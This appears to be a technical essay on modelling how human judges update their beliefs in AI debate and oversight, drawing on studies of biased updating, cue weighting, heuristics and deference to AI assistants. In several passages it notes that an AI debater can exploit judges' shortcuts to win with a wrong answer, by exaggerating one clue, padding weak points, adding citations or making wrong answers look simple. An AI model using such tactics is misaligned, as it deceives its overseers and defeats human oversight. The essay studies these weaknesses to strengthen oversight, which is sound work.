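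If θ = 0.6 and $q$ = 0.3, a judge who reads two arguments as favouring "yes" will be 69% sure that the answer is "yes", but should be only 65% sure, because the judge might have misread a second argument that favoured "no".

The error can be large enough to reverse the conclusion. Suppose the judge reads four arguments as "yes" and then three as "no". They count one more "yes" than "no" and put the probability of "yes" at 60%, but the correct figure is 46%. The judge probably misread some of the "yes" arguments, whereas they registered each "no" despite leaning towards "yes", so the three "no" readings should count for more. This is an example of Rabin and Schrag's result that the answer a biased person believes may be more likely wrong than right.

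A longer debate doesn't necessarily help. When the judge wrongly favours "yes", 40% of arguments really do point to "yes", and the judge misreads 30% of the rest, so 58% of all arguments look like support. A judge with these values has a 23% chance of eventually becoming almost certain of the wrong answer, however many arguments they read. The danger of permanent error begins when

$$q > 1 - \frac{1}{2\theta}$$

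For θ = 0.6 the threshold is one in six. It rises as the arguments become more reliable, reaching 44% for θ = 0.9.

In a debate, the judge knows which side is speaking, but can still misread an argument by, for example, taking a sound objection for a desperate one. A modeller can distinguish misreading from a high $a$ by looking at individual judges. Suppose many judges are at 70% for "yes" and read a "no" argument worth 1. If 30% of them misread it, those judges rise to 86% and the rest fall to 46%. If they all read it correctly but have $a$ at 1.4, they all end up near 55%. The average across judges is similar in the two cases, so it isn't enough to tell them apart.

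### The belief-adjustment model

Hogarth and Einhorn (1992), in *Order Effects in Belief Updating*, describe a process in which people start from their current belief and adjust it for each new item. The size of the adjustment depends on how much room the belief has to move:

$$S_k = S_{k-1} + w_k\,(s_k - R)$$

Here $S_k$ is the belief after item $k$, between 0 and 1, and $s_k$ is how strongly the item supports the claim, from −1 to +1. The reference point $R$ is 0 when people judge whether evidence supports or contradicts a claim. The weight $w_k$ is $\alpha S_{k-1}$ for negative evidence and $\beta(1 - S_{k-1})$ for positive evidence, where α and β are the person's sensitivity to negative and positive evidence.

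With full sensitivity (α = β = 1), a judge who starts at 0.5 and reads two equally strong, opposing arguments ends up on the side of whichever came last:

| | Supporting argument first | Opposing argument first |
|---|---|---|
| Start | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| After the first argument | 0.50 + 0.50 × 0.6 = 0.80 | 0.50 − 0.50 × 0.6 = 0.20 |
| After the second argument | 0.80 − 0.80 × 0.6 = 0.32 | 0.20 + 0.80 × 0.6 = 0.68 |

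The cause is a contrast effect. *Information Sequence, Response Mode and Asset Valuation Judgment* (Ibrahim and Shehata, 1993) explains that a stronger belief loses more from negative information and gains less from positive information. The opposing argument lowers a belief of 0.5 by 0.3, but it lowers a belief of 0.8 by 0.48. A Bayesian whose belief dropped from 0.5 to 0.2 after reading the argument would drop from 0.8 to just 0.5.

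For two opposing arguments, the gap between the final beliefs that the two orders produce is the product of the arguments' strengths, each multiplied by the relevant sensitivity. The gap is 0.6 × 0.6 = 0.36 here, and would be 0.09 if α and β were both 0.5. The starting belief does not affect it. Arguments that are further apart should therefore produce more recency. *Order effects in belief updating with consistent and inconsistent evidence* (1993) confirmed this, and found recency even in people trained to understand the task. *Learning from examples does not prevent order effects in belief revision* (2010) reached a similar conclusion with people who learned by trial and error to classify aircraft as hostile or commercial from two clues.

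Neglect of priors also produces recency, so a modeller who finds recency has to work out which model explains it. Presenting two arguments for the same side can help distinguish them. In the belief-adjustment model, the order of these arguments doesn't matter. Starting from 0.5, supporting arguments of 0.6 and 0.2 lead to 0.84 in either order. But if the judge neglects priors, with $a$ at 0.6, two supporting arguments worth 1.5 and 0.5 in log-odds take an undecided judge to 80% if the stronger one comes first and to 86% if it comes last. An experimenter could test this by giving one debater two turns in a row.

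### How asking can change the verdict

The model's predictions for mixed evidence depend on when people have to answer. If they report a belief after each item, they adjust it step by step, and the model predicts recency. If they answer only at the end of a short, simple series, they tend to form an impression from the first items and adjust it once for the rest, which produces primacy. If the material is too complex to hold in mind, they adjust step by step even when they answer only at the end, which again produces recency. In a long series, people become less sensitive to new items, which favours primacy.

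Suppose two debaters alternate for six turns, always with arguments of strength 0.6, and the judge adjusts fully after each one. The judge's belief in the first speaker's answer goes from 0.5 to 0.80, 0.32, 0.73, 0.29, 0.72 and finally 0.29, so the second speaker wins. Given the same arguments, a judge who waited until the end and weighed all six together would be at 0.5, and one who gave extra weight to the opening would pick the first speaker.

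Asking judges for a probability after every turn can therefore create the order effect that the experimenter wants to measure. To test this, the experimenter needs to randomise both the speaking order and whether judges report after every turn. If the last speaker's advantage is larger among judges who report every turn, the reporting is changing the verdicts. Developers should then collect training verdicts the same way they collected the data for the judge model.

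Michael and colleagues asked for a probability once per round, after the judge had read both debaters' speeches. This reduces the problem, but the modeller can't tell from the answers which speech moved the judge. Having the debaters write simultaneously doesn't remove the order effect, because the judge still reads one speech first. In the detective-story debates, judges answered only at the end and leaned towards the first speaker. This lean can't be counted as primacy, because it is confounded with the choice of story.

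### A test that needs no ground truth

All of these models assume something about how strong the arguments are. Augenblick and Rabin (2019), in *Belief Movement, Uncertainty Reduction, & Rational Updating*, found a way to test a series of beliefs without that knowledge, and without knowing the right answer. They compare two quantities. Movement is the sum of squared changes in the probability π, and uncertainty reduction is the fall in π(1 − π) from start to finish:

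$$M = \sum_{t}(\pi_{t+1} - \pi_t)^2 \qquad\qquad R = \pi_0(1-\pi_0) - \pi_T(1-\pi_T)$$

For a Bayesian the two are equal on average, whatever kind of evidence arrives. People who keep changing their minds should, on average, be learning something. The proof takes one line. For a single step, movement minus reduction simplifies to

$$(2\pi_t - 1)(\pi_t - \pi_{t+1})$$

A Bayesian can't predict which way their belief will move next, because if they could, they would already have updated. The second bracket therefore averages zero for any value of $\pi_t$, and so does the product.

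The belief-adjustment model produces the path 0.5, 0.8, 0.32. Movement along this path is 0.3² + 0.48² = 0.3204. Uncertainty falls from 0.25 to 0.2176, a reduction of 0.0324, so movement is about ten times the reduction in uncertainty.

A single path doesn't prove that the judge isn't a Bayesian, because the equality holds only on average. Suppose a Bayesian judge gives "yes" a probability of 0.8 and expects the final argument either to settle the question in favour of "yes" or to lower that probability to 0.32. For 0.8 to be the right belief, the drop must happen 29% of the time. Movement is then far larger than the reduction in uncertainty, while in the other 71% of cases it is smaller (0.04 against 0.16). Averaged over both outcomes, movement and reduction are both 0.096.

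A single path is evidence against Bayesian updating only if its movement is extreme. Augenblick and Rabin show that, for someone who starts at 50%, movement above 2.69 is enough to reject Bayesian updating at the 5% level. The six-turn zigzag above has a movement of 1.04. No single path can show that a judge moves too little. With many paths, the modeller can test whether the average difference between movement and reduction is zero, but Augenblick and Rabin advise against this unless total movement is at least 3. Reaching 3 would take three paths like the zigzag or about ten like 0.5, 0.8, 0.32, and many more if judges barely move.

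The result says something about which weights are wrong:

| Bias | Weight | Movement against uncertainty reduction | Compared with a Bayesian who sees the same evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neglect of priors | $a < 1$ | Too much movement | Moves more, ends less certain |
| Overweighting of priors | $a > 1$ | Too little | Moves less, ends more certain |
| Overreaction | $b > 1$ | Too much | Moves more, ends more certain |
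| Conservatism | $b < 1$ | Too little | Moves less, ends less certain |

Over a series of signals, the two results for priors hold only if the bias is strong enough. To use the last column, the modeller has to know what a Bayesian would have believed, which again depends on the strength of the evidence. Biases can also cancel out. If people underweight both priors and evidence, as Benjamin concluded, the excess movement from underweighting priors may offset the missing movement from underweighting evidence, and the judge will pass the test despite both biases.

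Augenblick and Rabin applied the test to more than three thousand forecasters who updated their predictions of nearly 300 geopolitical events. The forecasters' beliefs moved about 20% more than their uncertainty fell. In a large sports betting market, the movement in prices was close to the fall in uncertainty. Forecasters whose beliefs moved a lot on one event tended to move a lot on others, so excess movement seems to be a fairly stable trait. If the same is true of debate judges, developers could use excess movement to help choose them.

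One problem with using the test on debates is noise, which adds movement without reducing uncertainty. If a judge's reports vary at random by about five percentage points, a six-turn debate gains 0.03 of spurious movement. In debates that reduce uncertainty by 0.15 on average, noise alone would make the measured movement exceed the reduction in uncertainty by 20%.

The choice of questions can also cause excess movement, because the equality assumes that the judge's starting beliefs are right on average. If experimenters pick topics on which people are mostly wrong, even a judge who responds perfectly to the arguments will show excess movement. For example, a judge whose confidence in a false claim falls from 70% to 0% has a movement of 0.49 and an uncertainty reduction of 0.21. The test can therefore be run without ground truth, but only on questions that nobody selected for being misleading.

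### How far AI arguments move judges

Two experiments have measured people's beliefs before and after debates between AIs. In *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims*, 68 judges assessed claims about COVID-19 in 448 debates and 448 consultancies, with GPT-4o as the debaters and consultants. Accuracy rose from 63.2% to 70.1% in the debates and fell from 61.4% to 60.0% in the consultancies. Debate had a clear advantage for judges with mainstream views. Sceptical judges became more accurate under both protocols, and the difference between the two could have been due to chance.

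*Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (Carro and colleagues, October 2026) reports a larger gain from a lower starting point. In the debate group, 92 people each judged one debate between two copies of Claude Opus 4.5, and their accuracy rose from 41.3% to 57.6%. Nineteen switched from the wrong answer to the right one and four switched the other way. Because the group started below 50%, random switching would also have produced some improvement, but it would have split the 23 switches roughly 14 to 9. Among the 80 people who faced a single consultant, accuracy fell from 51.3% to 48.8%, but average confidence rose from 57 to 73, a bigger increase than in the debates. The difference between the two groups' final scores could easily be chance, so the evidence for debate comes from the changes within each group.

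The judges who began with a false general view improved most, from 20.0% to 44.4%, although this change was not significant on its own after correction for multiple tests. They were still wrong more often than right. This could mean that they resisted the arguments, but a Bayesian with a strong prior and moderately strong evidence would show the same pattern.

The COVID-19 consultancies show resistance more directly, because each judge heard only one side. When the consultant argued for what the judge already believed, the judge kept that answer in about 86% of sessions. When the consultant argued against it, the judge switched in about 60%. Rahman and colleagues write that disagreement frequently triggered resistance, but most of these judges switched. Of the 140 judges who started with the correct answer and heard a consultant argue for the wrong one, 49% kept their answer. Judges with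 mainstream views were easier to talk out of a correct answer than sceptics were (39.5% kept it, compared with 60.9%). At least in consultancy, undue deference to the AI looks like a bigger problem than stubbornness.

In the debates, judges who began with the wrong answer switched to the right one 62% of the time if their confidence was low, 50% if it was moderate and 33% if it was high. A Bayesian would also switch less often when more confident, so this pattern isn't evidence of bias.

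### When checking an answer strengthens a false belief

The best evidence of non-Bayesian updating in AI oversight comes from a study that did not involve debate. Recchia and colleagues recruited 106 freelancers to answer 48 two-choice questions on contract law, evidence law, surgery and the constructed language Lojban. For each question, participants gave a probability before seeing GPT-4's answer, another after seeing it, and a third after about 20 minutes of online research. They knew the AI was usually, but not always, right. Its accuracy was 75%.

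Research made participants more confident in the AI's answer on average, even when the answer was wrong. This conflicts with the Bayesian benchmark more clearly than any result in the debate studies. When an answer is wrong, the average value of $e_t$ in its favour is negative, so a Bayesian who understands how reliable the research is should lose confidence in the answer on average. Participants moved less towards the AI when it was wrong, so the research was of some use. But their final accuracy, 73% in one group and 74% in the other, was no better than if they had accepted every answer the AI gave.

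Recchia and colleagues call this confirmation bias. Their participants' written explanations suggest a particular version of it, in which several people reasoned that the AI was probably right because they had found nothing to contradict it. Finding no contradiction is weak evidence when the searcher is a beginner in surgery or Lojban, who would often miss one. In the two-weight model, this reasoning corresponds to a $b$ that is too high for one kind of evidence. The bias could also come from misreading evidence, as in Rabin and Schrag's model, or from a habit of searching only for supporting material. Three probabilities per question can't separate these explanations, because nobody recorded what each person read and how they reacted to it. The AI was also wrong on only 12 questions, and the web may have been unusually misleading about some of them.

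The team's earlier experiment with 192 people suggests that reading arguments for both sides helps. Half of the participants read the AI's arguments for both answers before they talked to it about the question. According to the extended version of Recchia and colleagues' paper, these arguments improved accuracy on the questions the model got wrong. Overall, participants who read the arguments were right 73% of the time, compared with 69% for those who did not, but the model alone was right 75% of the time.

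### Prior belief and the perceived strength of arguments

The two-weight model treats an argument's strength as the same for every judge. Deans-Browne and Singmann (2026), in *For Everyday Arguments Prior Beliefs Play a Larger Role on Perceived Quality*, give good reason to doubt this. They asked people how far they agreed with eight political claims, such as that abortion should be legal, and had them rate the quality of an argument for each. People rated good arguments above bad ones, but their agreement with the claim affected their ratings more. In the first experiment, the effect of agreement was about three times as large as the effect of argument quality, according to Hedrih (2025) in *People struggle to separate argument quality from their own political opinions*. In the second experiment, half of the participants rated the arguments before stating their beliefs, and the results were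 the same.

The third experiment included arguments that contradicted themselves. For each topic, the left-leaning and right-leaning versions used essentially the same sentences in a different order but reached opposite conclusions. Participants still gave higher ratings to the version that matched their politics.

This isn't necessarily irrational. Someone with good reasons to think a claim is false also has some reason to suspect the evidence offered for it. The experiments also measured how good people thought an argument was, not how far it changed their minds, and most of the topics have no agreed answer to score those judgements against. If a modeller measures $e_t$ using ratings of argument strength from people who already hold a view, the ratings will partly measure that view. If the raters mostly believe in draining batteries, they will rate the arguments for "yes" too highly, and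 a judge who weighs those arguments correctly will seem biased towards "no".

### Which studies can test a turn-by-turn model

| Study | Participants | When they recorded beliefs |
|---|---|---|
| Rahman and colleagues | 68 judges, 896 sessions | Before and after |
| Carro and colleagues, single judges | 92 in debates, 80 in consultancies | Before and after |
| Recchia and colleagues, earlier experiment | 192 people, 4 questions each | Before and after |
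| Recchia and colleagues, main experiment | 106 people, 48 questions each | Before, after the AI's answer and after research |
| Deans-Browne and Singmann | Three experiments on ratings of arguments | Once |
| Michael and colleagues | 413 debates and consultancies | At the start and after every round |

Data collected only before and after a debate can't test a turn-by-turn model, because they don't show which argument moved the judge. Rahman et al. and Carro et al. also recorded confidence ratings instead of probabilities. The main experiment in Recchia et al. recorded probabilities, with two updates per question, which is enough for a rough version of the movement test but not for a model of debate.

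Only Michael and colleagues recorded the judge's probability after every round of debate. On average, debates between people moved the judge towards the right answer by 0.09 bits per round, where going from 50% to certainty is one bit. For the 87 debates with AI debaters, the average was 0.00, even though judges picked the right answer in 78% of them. This is because a few confident mistakes outweigh many correct but cautious verdicts on this scale. Some of the mistakes look like recency effects. In 8% of the human debates that judges got wrong, the judge had just changed sides and ended the debate before anyone could reply.

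However, these judges started with almost no opinion about the stories, so their data provide little evidence about how people give up a belief they already held. None of the six studies had judges with strong prior beliefs report a probability after every turn.

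## Modelling the shortcuts judges use

Turn-by-turn models of belief assume that the judge gives every argument some weight. A judge with thirty seconds per verdict may instead look for one decisive fact, count the points on each side, or copy an AI assistant's recommendation. These shortcuts often lead to the same verdict, but each has its own weakness. A debater arguing for the wrong answer can exaggerate a single clue to mislead a judge who looks for one decisive fact, or add weak points to mislead a judge who counts them.

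### Comparing the judge's cues with the truth

The lens model, which the psychologist Egon Brunswik developed in the 1950s, treats the judge as someone who can't see the right answer directly and has to infer it from cues. In the form that *Whose Alignment?* (2026) describes, the modeller runs a regression of the judgments on the cues. A second regression predicts the ground truth from the same cues, and the modeller compares the weights. For a set of debates with known answers, the standardised weights might look like this:

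| Cue that favours a side | Weight in predicting the right side | Weight in predicting the judge's verdict |
|---|---|---|
| Physical evidence | 0.6 | 0.3 |
| Citations | 0.3 | 0.2 |
| Confident tone | 0 | 0.3 |
| Length | 0 | 0.4 |

This judge gives too little weight to physical evidence and too much to tone and length, which have no connection with who is right. *Represented but misread* (2026), a study of language models as judges, uses the standard equation for the cost of such mistakes:

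$$\text{achievement} = R_s R_e\,G + C\,\sqrt{(1-R_s^2)(1-R_e^2)}$$

Achievement is the correlation between the judge's verdicts and the truth. $R_e$ measures how well the cues predict the truth, and $R_s$ measures how well they predict the verdicts. $G$ is the correlation between the two sets of predictions, so it is high when the judge's weights are in the right proportions. $C$ is the correlation between the residuals of the two regressions.

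If the cues in the table are unrelated to each other, $R_e$ is 0.67, $R_s$ is 0.62 and $G$ is 0.58. With $C$ at zero, achievement is 0.24. Applying the same weights with perfect consistency would raise it to 0.39. Pooling many judges with these weights could raise it to roughly the same level at most, because pooling reduces inconsistency but doesn't correct the weights. Correcting the weights but keeping the inconsistency would give 0.41, and fixing both would give 0.67.

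A positive $C$ means the judge responds to something valid that the cues leave out, such as whether a debater has answered an objection. Debate relies on judges who can follow the reasoning, so it is a good sign when a judge's accuracy comes mostly from $C$.

*Represented but misread* had language models judge whether reviews were truthful. After post-training, the stage that turns a raw model into an assistant, all of them treated long, detailed reviews as truthful, although that cue's correlation with the truth was only 0.03. They made no use of first-person pronouns, the most valid single cue, which had a correlation of −0.33. For most of the models, $G$ was between −0.49 and −0.61, so they weighted the cues in the wrong direction overall. A meta-analysis by Karelaia and Hogarth, cited in *Whose Alignment?*, found that people misweight cues too.

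Estimating a single judge's weights takes many verdicts. *Abstract Priorities, Concrete Rewards* (2026) applied the lens model to people's preferences between AI responses and found stable differences between people, but the weights estimated for any one person from a short history were poorly reproducible. The paper also separates the measured features of a response from the qualities people perceive in it. A judge with a low weight on word count may therefore still favour answers that seem thorough.

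### Rules that leave information out

A lens model can give length a positive weight even if the judge ignores length after finding physical evidence, because the judge still uses it in debates without such evidence. A rule-based model describes the steps the judge follows, which are to look for physical evidence first and consider length only if there is none.

In take-the-best, a judge compares two options one cue at a time, starting with the cue they consider most reliable. The judge stops at the first cue that favours one option and picks that option, or guesses if no cue does. *On the complexity of traffic judges' decisions* (Leiser and Schatzberg, 2008) gives the example of choosing the larger of two German cities. Someone who has heard of only one of them picks that one and considers nothing else.

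Tallying uses all the cues but ignores their importance. The judge counts how many favour each side and picks the side with more.

A fast-and-frugal tree is a short series of yes-or-no questions, each of which can end the decision. Suppose a judge must accept or reject an AI's answer about laptop batteries. If the answer contradicts something the judge is sure of, the judge rejects it. Otherwise, if it cites the manufacturer, the judge accepts it. If it doesn't, the judge accepts it only if it explains its reasoning. The order of the questions matters because a judge who asked about the manufacturer first would accept any answer that cited it, even one that contradicted something the judge was sure of. An AI could then learn to add the citation every time.

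### One debate, opposite verdicts

Two AIs debate who stole a painting. Debater A has the only physical evidence, a footprint. Debater B has more citations from the case file, a more confident tone and longer speeches. A judge who adds up weighted cues might give physical evidence 1.0, citations 0.5, confidence 0.4 and length 0.3. Subtracting B's cues from A's gives 1.0 − 0.5 − 0.4 − 0.3 = −0.2, so this judge picks B. A judge who uses take-the-best checks the cues in order of weight, starting with physical evidence, and picks A without checking the rest. A judge who uses tallying ignores the weights, counts three cues for B and one for A, and picks B.

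To tell the three rules apart, the experimenter needs a second debate in which the speeches are equally long:

| Debate | Physical evidence | Citations | Confidence | Length | Weighted sum | Take-the-best | Tallying |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | A | B | B | B | B (−0.2) | A | B |
| 2 | A | B | B | Equal | A (+0.1) | A | B |
| 3 | A | A | B | B | A (+0.8) | A | Tie |
| 4 | A | A | A | A | A (+2.2) | A | A |

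In the first two debates, a judge who picks B and then A fits only the weighted sum. A judge who picks A both times fits take-the-best, and one who picks B both times fits tallying. The fourth debate doesn't help distinguish these rules.

Most debates resemble the fourth more than the first. If each cue can favour A, B or neither, there are 40 distinct patterns, counting mirror images once and leaving out the case where no cue favours either side. The weighted sum and take-the-best disagree on only two of them. A modeller who collects debates at random could therefore find that both rules predict nearly every verdict and learn almost nothing about which one the judges use.

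Debates chosen to make the rules disagree can show which rule a judge uses with far fewer verdicts. If judges follow their rule but slip 10% of the time, a verdict for A in the first debate is nine times as likely under take-the-best as under the weighted sum. If the same judge also gives the take-the-best verdict in a different debate of this kind, the two verdicts together are 81 times as likely under take-the-best.

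Response times can help tell the two strategies apart even when they give the same verdict. A judge using take-the-best should decide the first debate, which needs only one cue, faster than a debate with no physical evidence in which the other three cues all favour A, which needs two. If totals near zero take longer to decide, a judge who adds up weights should be slower in the first debate, where the total is −0.2, than in the second, where it is 1.2. Leiser and Schatzberg describe laboratory work by Nosofsky and Bergert in which response times suggested that participants with extensive practice had merged related features into new cues and then checked these in order, much as in take-the-best.

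In a real debate, differences in reading time would probably hide such effects. An experimenter could put each piece of evidence behind a button and record which ones the judge opens, but this might encourage shortcuts. In a review cited by Leiser and Schatzberg, Bröder and Newell observe that the effort of using more cues lies mainly in finding the information rather than combining it. A judge who already has the whole transcript on screen has less reason to stop early.

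### How simple rules fared on real courts

Dhami (2003), in *Psychological Models of Professional Decision Making*, tested how well two models predicted magistrates' bail decisions in two English courts. The first weighs and combines the many relevant facts about a defendant, as due process requires. The second, the matching heuristic, is a fast-and-frugal tree. It checks a few cues in order, predicts the harsher decision as soon as one of them points that way, and otherwise predicts the lenient one.

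The matching heuristic predicted decisions better in both courts. The magistrates seemed to rely on what the police, the prosecution and the previous bench had decided, which Dhami calls "passing the buck". Those earlier decisions weren't significantly related to the characteristics of the case. This is worrying for anyone who relies on human approval of AI decisions, because a second decision adds little if it mostly copies the first.

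*Man and Machine* (Dyevre and Shahvaroughi, 2026) describes an earlier experiment by Dhami and Ayton with hypothetical cases, in which a rule using only two factors gave the best fit for 75.5% of participants. It also describes Beebe's study of trademark disputes, in which US federal courts claimed to apply tests with up to thirteen factors but appeared to use only two.

Bröder objected that Dhami and Ayton's comparison was unfair. The number of cues in the matching heuristic could be adjusted to fit the data, whereas the weighted model had to use every cue. Leiser and Schatzberg allowed this adjustment in both models and tried several versions of each on 639 sentences from two traffic judges in an Israeli city. They fitted each model to a random half of the cases, used it to predict whether sentences in the other half were harsh or lenient, and repeated this 50 times.

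With these precautions, the heuristic no longer outperformed the weighted model, which did slightly better, though not significantly. The heuristic was the simpler description, using fewer than two cues on average, compared with between six and nine for the weighted model. But neither model described the sentences well. The heuristic predicted about 61% of held-out cases, where guessing would get 50%.

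The two traffic judges also relied on different cues. How strongly a cue predicted harshness in one judge was almost unrelated to how strongly it predicted harshness in the other (a correlation of 0.07). One judge reacted to combinations of cues and the other apparently didn't, so a rule fitted to their pooled sentences might describe neither judge. Dhami and Belton note in *On getting inside the judge’s mind* that critics can dismiss research that analyses judges together as uninformative about how any particular judge thinks.

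### Quick answers and overrides

Researchers can also detect a shortcut from the particular wrong answer it leads people to give. Guthrie, Rachlinski and Wistrich (2002), in *Judging by Heuristic*, tested 167 US federal magistrate judges for five such errors. The judges were as prone as other experts and laypeople to anchoring, hindsight bias and egocentric bias. They were less prone than those groups to framing effects and the inverse fallacy, which is confusing the chance of the evidence given the cause with the chance of the cause given the evidence.

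For the inverse fallacy, the judges considered a barrel that had fallen on a passer-by. Workers secured barrels negligently once in a thousand times. A negligently secured barrel broke loose 90% of the time, and a safely secured one 1% of the time. The chance that negligence caused the accident is

$$\frac{0.001 \times 0.9}{0.001 \times 0.9 + 0.999 \times 0.01} \approx 8\%$$

About 40% of the judges chose the correct range, 0–25%, and about as many chose 76–100%, as if the 90% were the answer. Fewer than 20% of doctors had solved a nearly identical medical problem.

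In *Blinking on the Bench*, Guthrie, Rachlinski and Wistrich (2007) propose a model to explain such results, in which trial judges form an intuitive answer and sometimes override it by deliberating. They gave 252 Florida trial judges the Cognitive Reflection Test, three short problems that each have a tempting wrong answer. One problem is to find the price of a ball when a bat and the ball cost $1.10 together and the bat costs $1 more than the ball. The correct answer is 5 cents, but 10 cents comes to mind first.

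The judges averaged 1.23 correct answers out of three, between the scores of students at Michigan and Harvard. On the bat-and-ball problem, 181 judges were wrong, and 175 of those said 10 cents. These judges expected 91% of their colleagues to get it right, while those who had answered correctly expected 65%.

The same article describes how an irrelevant number can become the starting point for an estimate. Judges set damages for a man who had lost an arm in a road accident. Half learned that his lawyer had demanded $10 million in settlement talks, and the others learned only that he wanted a significant payment. The median award was $1 million in the first group and $700,000 in the second. An AI debater can introduce a number in the same way, and the experimenter doesn't control this as they do speaking order.

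The trigger for an override is less clear. Knowing how an appeal had ended strongly affected judges' views of which outcome had been most likely. But learning that a car search had turned up drugs and a murder weapon made little difference to whether judges thought the police officer had sufficient grounds for it. About 28% of judges who knew the result found sufficient grounds, compared with 24% of those who didn't. Guthrie and colleagues suggest that the intricate rules on searches made judges wary of trusting their intuition. If that is right, people judging AI answers may scrutinise simple-looking ones less than complicated ones, but these experiments didn't test this.

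### Judges who build a story

In cue models, a piece of evidence has a fixed meaning and the judge either uses it or doesn't. The psychologists Nancy Pennington and Reid Hastie proposed instead that jurors arrange the evidence into a story of what happened, fill the gaps from general knowledge, and choose the verdict that best matches the story. Jurors prefer a story that covers most of the evidence, is coherent and has no good alternative.

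This account predicts that the order of the evidence can change the verdict even when every cue stays the same. In *Explanation-Based Decision Making* (1988), Pennington and Hastie gave mock jurors the evidence from a murder trial. Each side's evidence came either in story order, meaning the order of the events, or scattered across witnesses. When only the prosecution's evidence was in story order, 78% of jurors voted guilty, compared with 31% when only the defence's was. A cue model could fit this result only by adding story order as another cue.

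Holyoak and Simon (1999), in *Bidirectional Reasoning in Decision Making by Constraint Satisfaction*, had students decide a fictional lawsuit over a message posted online and rate general points that bore on it, such as whether a message board is more like a newspaper or a telephone network. At first, the ratings of different points were largely unrelated. As the students reached a verdict, their ratings shifted to support it.

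A minimal model shows what such reinterpretation can do. Suppose two arguments have strengths of 1.0 and −0.8 in log-odds, and the judge's overall lean $T$ changes the perceived strength of each by $0.4\,T$. The judge's beliefs settle where

$$T = (1.0 + 0.4\,T) + (-0.8 + 0.4\,T)$$

which gives $T = 1.0$, or a 73% chance for the first side. Simply adding the two arguments would give 0.2, or 55%. The judge now rates the opposing argument at only −0.4.

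If the first argument weakens from 1.0 to 0.6, $T$ becomes −1.0 and the judge's probability falls to 27%. The perceived strength of the second argument changes from −0.4 to −1.2, although the argument itself is the same. A cue model predicts a drop from 55% to 45% and no change in how the judge rates the second argument. To test this in a debate, the experimenter could give half of the judges a stronger version of one clue and have all of them rate an unrelated clue before the verdict. Collecting ratings only after the verdict wouldn't be enough, because judges might adjust them to justify their choice.

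This possibility also makes the detective-story results harder to interpret. Liu and colleagues' anchoring device tied a side's later arguments to the facts in its opening, and it may have worked by making that side's case a more coherent story. The signed regression can't distinguish this explanation from a tendency to overweight first impressions.

### Following an AI assistant

Developers increasingly give judges an AI assistant, which creates another shortcut. Two parameters describe how well a judge uses it. Shi, Christ and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Human-AI Complementarity for AI Safety*, call them $q_1$, the chance that the judge is right when the AI is right, and $q_0$, the chance that the judge is right when the AI is wrong. If the AI is right with probability $a$, the judge's overall accuracy is

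$$a\,q_1 + (1-a)\,q_0$$

On a yes-or-no question, the judge follows the AI with probability $q_1$ when it is right and $1-q_0$ when it is wrong.

Jain, Bridgers and colleagues (2025), in *Human-AI Complementarity*, measured both parameters for people checking facts in answers from Google's Gemini. They compared nine forms of assistance with none, using different participants for each. These results are for the 280 sentences on which the AI fact-checker was least confident, where it was right 60.5% of the time:

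| What the participants saw | Right when the AI was right | Right when the AI was wrong | Right overall |
|---|---|---|---|
| No assistance | 71% | 62% | 67% |
| Search results and selected quotations | 79% | 64% | 73% |
| The same, plus the AI's reasoning and verdicts | 86% | About 45% | 70% |

The 45% follows from the other figures in its row. Both forms of assistance raised overall accuracy a little, but with the AI's reasoning and verdicts, participants caught far fewer of its errors. When the AI was wrong, they lost about 27% of the answers they would have got right on their own, and when it was right, they gained about 51% of those they would have got wrong. They were more likely to follow the AI when it was right, but not by enough to do better than with the quotations alone.

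If these rates held elsewhere, showing people the AI's reasoning and verdicts would improve their accuracy whenever the AI was right more than about 53% of the time. That is a poor reason to show them, because people are there to catch the AI's errors, so the parameter that matters for oversight is $q_0$.

Jain and colleagues also showed participants two AI reports arguing for opposite verdicts, much like a one-turn debate. This didn't make participants over-rely on the AI, but it didn't help them when the AI was right either. They may have ignored both reports. Paying a bonus for accuracy didn't reduce over-reliance on the AI's reasoning and verdicts.

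The parameters also change with practice. In a later round with the same pool of participants, unassisted accuracy on the full set of sentences rose from 75% to 83%. On the sentences where the AI was least confident, the quotations no longer helped, and showing the AI's reasoning, verdicts and confidence made people significantly less accurate than they were with no assistance. A deference model fitted to beginners may therefore be wrong for the same people a few months later.

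Shi and colleagues found a similar loss of useful corrections on a wider range of tasks, including spotting deception and unsafe plans. They collected 35,613 judgments from 416 people and took the most common answer of three people on each question. When people saw three candidate answers from the AI in random order, accuracy barely changed overall, from 62.5% to 61.7%, but fell from 36.7% to 20.6% on questions the AI got wrong. When the AI instead split the task into parts and filled in most of them, accuracy rose to 64.5% overall but fell from 36.2% to 21.8% on questions the AI got wrong. These comparisons are observational, so something other than the assistance may explain part of the difference.

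Court judges may be less deferential. In a randomised field trial that Dyevre and Shahvaroughi review, judges followed a risk-assessment tool's recommendations 70% of the time, and their error rates didn't differ significantly from those of judges without the tool. The review finds no evidence of over-reliance in the courts. Judges would have agreed with many of the recommendations anyway, so to estimate deference, the modeller also needs to know what they would have decided without the tool.

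### Judges who switch between rules

A single rule may fit badly because judges differ or because each judge uses several rules. A mixture model allows for both. If a share $\pi_k$ of judges uses rule $k$, the probability of judge $i$'s whole set of verdicts is

$$P(y_{i1},\dots,y_{in}) = \sum_k \pi_k \prod_{j=1}^{n} P_k(y_{ij})$$

Here $P_k(y_{ij})$ is the probability that someone using rule $k$ gives verdict $y_{ij}$ in debate $j$. If judges instead switch rules between debates, the sum goes inside the product, and $\pi_k$ is the probability of using rule $k$ in any given debate.

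In the painting debate, suppose 58% of judges pick A. With a 10% rate of slips, this could mean that 60% of judges always use take-the-best and 40% always add up weights, since 0.6 × 0.9 + 0.4 × 0.1 = 0.58. It could equally mean that every judge uses take-the-best 60% of the time and adds up weights otherwise. One verdict per judge can't distinguish these explanations, but several can. Over five debates of this kind, about 35% of judges will pick the side take-the-best favours in all five if each judge keeps to one rule, compared with only about 7% if they all switch between rules.

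The chance that a judge uses each rule can depend on the situation. For example, a modeller could make take-the-best more likely as the time limit gets shorter, or make copying an AI assistant more likely as the confidence it displays increases. Guthrie and colleagues' account fits the same form, with an intuitive rule, a deliberate rule, and a chance that the deliberate rule overrides the intuitive one, which may depend on how difficult the problem looks.

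This flexibility makes mixtures easy to overfit. With enough rules and freely chosen proportions, a mixture can reproduce almost any pattern of verdicts, including guesses. The modeller should include guessing as one of the rules, fix the set of rules before looking at the verdicts, and check predictions on debates in which the rules disagree. The modeller should also check the proportions again after the AI has trained against the judges. An AI that learns to make wrong answers look simple could lead judges to use their quick rule more often, and the old proportions would then give wrong predictions even if the model described every rule correctly.

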